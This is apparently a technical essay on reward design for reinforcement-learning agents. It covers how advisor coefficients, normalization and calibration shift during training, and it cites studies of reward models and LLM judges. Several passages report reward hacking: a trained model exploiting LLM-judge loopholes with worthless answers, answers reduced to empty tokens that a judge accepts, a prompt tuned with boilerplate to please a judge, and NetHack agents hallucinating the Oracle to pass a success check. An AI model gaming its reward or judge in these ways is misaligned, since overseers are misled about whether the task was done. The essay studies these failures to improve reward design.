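| Method | Advisor's coefficient, game score | Advisor's coefficient, other tasks | First-time advisor rewards of 1 that equal one success |
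|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| ONI, classifier | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1,250 |
| ONI, lookup table | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| ONI, comparisons | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out discounting over time, which reduces the value of a distant success. It is also not in the same units for every method, since a reward of 1 means a message scored one standard deviation above the mean in Motif and the comparison variant of ONI, but any message labeled "helpful" in the other two ONI variants.

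The advisor's term may vary slightly more with comparisons than with yes/no labels, even though the table gives comparisons half the coefficient. If the comparison scores follow a normal distribution and those below the mean become zero, their standard deviation is 0.58, or 0.03 after multiplying by the coefficient of 0.05. If 5% of messages are labeled "helpful", the labels' standard deviation is 0.22, or 0.02 after multiplying by the coefficient of 0.1. The table is therefore not evidence that comparisons need half the weight of yes/no labels.

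Zheng and colleagues varied the coefficient within each method. With yes/no labels, larger values worked better on the tasks with rare rewards, and smaller values worked better on the game score, where the environment already gives frequent feedback. The comparison variant was less sensitive to the coefficient, though it did slightly better with larger values on the tasks with rare rewards. The final settings are the ones that worked for each method, so these sweeps don't show how the methods would compare at equal effective weight.

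Klissarov and colleagues tuned their baselines in a similar way. They kept the coefficient on the game score at 1, tried coefficients between 0.0001 and 10 for two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, and settled on 0.1 for both. Each bonus therefore has a tenth of the game score's coefficient, while Motif's advisor has the same coefficient as the game score. Again, we can't infer influence from this tenfold difference without measuring how widely each term varies over the episodes the agent plays.

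## What changes once the agent learns from the scores

Designers usually measure an advisor's errors before training, on a fixed set of behaviour. Training then makes rewarded behaviour more common, whether or not it deserved the reward, so the agent spends more and more time in states that the advisor overrates.

Suppose a random agent spends 1% of its time in states that deserve a reward, 1% in states that the scorer rewards by mistake, and 98% in ordinary states that earn nothing. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of a rewarded state relative to an ordinary one:

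| Rounds of training | Deserving states | Wrongly rewarded states | Ordinary states | Scorer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 75% | 88% |
| 7 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 64% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 5% | 52% |

The scorer is the same in every row. Half of its rewards were wrong from the start, but this was hard to see among the many ordinary states. Accuracy can fall below 50% if the agent can reach the mistakes more easily than the successes.

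A calibrated threshold loses its guarantee in the same way. A cut-off just above the highest score from 199 failed attempts lets a new failure through with probability at most 0.5%, provided that new failures resemble the old ones. If training doubles the odds that a failure passes, and does so ten times over, about 84% of the agent's failures will pass. BiMI sets its cut-off from successes in expert play, so it can also start to reject real successes. For example, an agent that climbs a ladder differently from the expert may get a lower score.

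### Which mistakes the agent finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO, using a language model's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, such as a bare claim to be correct. They defined each kind's exposure as how often the starting model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it.

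In a hypothetical example, the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time, but the model produces it only once in 1,000 answers, so it earns an average of 0.9 rewards per 1,000 answers. The judge accepts a second kind only 30% of the time, but the model produces it 20 times in 1,000, so it earns an average of 6. Training would probably reinforce the second kind first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

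The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. When Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard problems, the model exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Blocking a single kind of answer didn't help much. In two repeated runs, they used a rule to reject the kind that the model had exploited first, and the model exploited another kind only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

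The model exploited judges only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges it exploited accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. After standardizing within a group, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, so a successful trick counts about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give 0.8 and 0.36, a ratio of 2.2, so most of the difference comes from subtracting the mean. Lyu and colleagues didn't train without the division, and their hard and easy problems came from partly different sources.

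The starting model almost never produced these worthless answers by itself (19 times in about 175,000), so the researchers mixed them into its earlier training data. In control runs without this step, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. But exploitation can start without such data. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model's answers shrank to a few empty words that a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting.

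Exploits can also be less obvious. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to get better marks from a judge. The final prompt made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of terms the judge favoured. In another example from the paper, the judge's error rate was misleading even before anything had adapted to the judge. After the developers tuned the judge on 15 directories of code, it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

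### A judge that mostly stayed calibrated

A fixed judge doesn't always fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge that reports the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 answers from four other models, and then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on its probabilities for 100 steps. Over the 25,600 answers the model produced during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the model was exploiting the judge.

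In a separate run on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The agent probably didn't cause this by exploiting the judge, because the share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10% during the run.

A change in the base rate could explain both results. About 36% of the calibration answers were correct. If the judge's scores for correct answers and for wrong answers keep the same distributions, but only 17% of the new answers are correct, the odds have to shrink by the factor

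$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36$$

A reported probability of 0.5 should then be about 0.27. On the full set of problems, where the model's answers were right more often than the calibration answers, the same effect would make the judge too cautious, which is what happened. So an agent's improvement can make a calibration inaccurate even if the agent never exploits anything. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

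The researchers used their own company's product as the judge and ran each kind of reward only once. A hundred steps may also be too few for exploitation to appear. When Lyu and colleagues deliberately built a judge with a large loophole, the model didn't begin exploiting the loophole until step 150.

### When the mean and standard deviation move

As the agent changes, so do the scores it receives. Suppose they have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 early in training, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 later. With running statistics that have caught up and a nominal coefficient of 0.1, the composite reward changes as follows:

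| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized value of a score of 8 | +2 | 0 |
| Standardized value of a score of 6 | +1 | −4 |
| Standardized value of a one-point difference | 0.5 | 2 |
| The same difference in the composite reward | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The advisor's effective weight per point has quadrupled, although the coefficient is still 0.1. If one action earns 0.15 more from the environment and another gets one point more from the advisor, the agent should choose the first action early in training and the second later.

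As the agent's scores become more alike, standardizing them amplifies the advisor's noise along with the real differences. If the advisor's scores for the same input vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, noise makes up 4% of the variance in the early scores and 64% in the late ones. The average standardized score also stays near zero however much the agent improves, so the designer has to log the raw scores to see progress.

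Running statistics don't move straight from the old values to the new ones. While they still mix old and new scores, the gap between the two means counts as spread. If the scores change suddenly and a share $w$ of the statistics' weight is on new scores, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = (1-w)\cdot 2^2 + w\cdot 0.5^2 + w(1-w)(8-4)^2$$

| Weight on new scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Value of a score of 8 | Value of one point |
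|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 2.47 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 7.96 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The advisor's influence first falls slightly and then rises fivefold. Slower updates don't prevent this change, but they spread it over a longer period, which gives the agent time to adapt. If each update gives the newest batch a weight of 0.001, the statistics take about 2,300 updates to reach the 90% row. A plain average over all scores since the start changes more slowly as training goes on, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total.

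BiMI's discount for frequent rewards is also a running statistic. Huang and colleagues compute it from the previous round of play, so if the agent starts to exploit an instruction, the reward for that instruction falls one round later. Fixed statistics don't adjust in this way. But the discount reduces the reward just as much for an agent that has learned to follow the instruction correctly. When either agent stops, the reward rises again, and the agent may return to the same behavior.

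### Fixed statistics and reference examples

With fixed statistics, a score of 8 normalizes to +2 throughout training and each point always adds 0.5, so the goal stays the same. But the fixed mean no longer matches the agent's average score. If that average is now 8, the agent receives an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per step just for keeping the game going. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards would add up to a discounted total of 20 in an endless game.

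Motif uses fixed statistics, and for simplicity, Klissarov and colleagues also don't retrain its reward model on the new agent's play. To test how much the quality of the original data matters, they removed every comparison involving a game that scored above 700, and Motif's performance hardly dropped. It collapsed only when they lowered the limit to 400, but that also left just tens of thousands of comparisons, so the small dataset may have been the cause. A reward model can evidently guide an agent well beyond the level of play it was trained on, at least in a game where opening a door helps both beginners and experts.

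Another compromise is to update the mean slowly and keep the divisor fixed. In the example, the normalized value of a score of 8 then drifts from +2 to 0, which removes the incentive to prolong the game. Each raw point is still worth 0.5. But if a threshold is applied to the normalized score, the raw score needed to pass it rises with the mean.

Neither fixed nor running statistics show why the scores moved. The agent may have changed, or the designer may have retrained the reward model. To distinguish the two causes, the designer can store a few hundred messages and score them again after every retraining. If, for example, the mean score of these messages rises from 4 to 10 and the standard deviation from 2 to 5, the retraining caused the change, and the designer should switch to the new statistics. But if the stored messages' scores stay the same while the agent's scores rise, the agent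 is behaving differently, and rescaling would hide that.

The designer needs an independent check on the agent's recent play to tell whether the new behaviour is better or only overrated, because the stored messages can't show this. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores during training and looking for examples with unusually high rewards and weak independent support. It also treats thresholds and normalization schemes as parts of the reward function that should be documented and versioned with the reward model.

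### Retraining the reward model along the way

Retraining on recent behaviour corrects the reward model itself and not just its scale. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without new labels. Their reward model learns from comparisons between responses $a$ and $b$ that the original language model $\pi_1$ wrote. When the current model $\pi_i$ has moved away from it, they retrain with each old comparison weighted by

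$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)}{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_1(b)}$$

Comparisons between responses that the current model is still likely to write get more weight. On a summarization task, a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the trained model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training, 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two.

The weighting itself may explain only a small part of this gain. Unmodified weights would give a few comparisons nearly all the influence, so Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001. Even a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight. At each retraining, they also reset the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, so that it keeps the model near its current state. In a single-run comparison, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6%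 to 71.7%. Resetting the penalty without retraining the reward model raised it to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full gain.

Retraining more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because each time they retrain, they also restart the network that predicts the return, and its first predictions are poor. Changing the normalization during training may cause a similar problem, since predictions learned on the old scale no longer fit the new one.

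Computing the weights requires the probability that the original model gave to each response. Motif's messages come from many versions of an agent playing a game, so these probabilities would be hard to get. A designer who uses a language model as an advisor can instead ask it to label recent messages, as ONI does continually.

Updating a reward model on new labels doesn't guarantee a better one. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), simply updating the reward model during training quickly reduced its accuracy almost to chance, and the language model trained on it did worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Versions that balanced the updates were stable and beat the frozen reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) anchors the reward model with a set of human-labelled examples. In each round, it updates the model on samples from this set before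 scoring the unlabelled data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that continually adapting a reward model to the current responses sped up training.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Motif's agents hallucinated the Oracle instead of finding it, which shows how far an agent's behaviour can depart from what both of its rewards seem meant to encourage. The real Oracle is more than five levels down in NetHack's dungeon. According to Klissarov and colleagues, nobody had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With both rewards, Motif's agents succeeded about 30% of the time.

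In the games the researchers watched, the agents almost never left the first level. An agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, the monster whose corpse causes the hallucinations. Normally the agent attacked the next monster, but after eating the corpse it stayed peaceful and tried to survive the encounter. The trick worked only if that monster took on the Oracle's appearance before the hallucination wore off.

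Agents trained on either reward alone didn't learn this behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to unwanted behaviour when added.

Another experiment trained agents with a reworded prompt for the language model. The new prompt used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions" for the texts. The model had to summarize each message's meaning and obvious effect, comment on its own uncertainty, and say which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. The hints about good play were the same. Agents trained with this prompt went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. When the task was to maximize the game score, the rewording made no significant difference.

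Motif standardizes each reward model's scores, so both prompts produced scores with the same mean and standard deviation over the dataset, and the later steps followed the same rules. Because the agents still learned different behaviour, the cause must lie in how the scores ranked the messages or in the gaps between the scores. So giving two reward models' scores the same mean and spread doesn't give them the same influence on what the agent does, though the evidence is a single pair of prompts.

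We don't know whether a different transformation, such as ranks, a cap or a smaller coefficient, would have prevented the trick, because Klissarov and colleagues varied the threshold and the discount for repetition only in the game-score task. The mistaken reward came from the game, not the advisor. It was worth 500 after weighting, and transforming the advisor's scores would not change that. A more accurate advisor might not have helped either. Agents succeeded at this task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as advisor than with the smaller versions, and with the default prompt most of those successes were presumably hallucinated.

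Correcting the game's check did remove the trick. The modified task counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, and agents with both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often. To find out what normalization contributes, one could keep the original check and the default prompt, train agents with several transformations at matched effective weights, and record how many of their successes happen while they are hallucinating.
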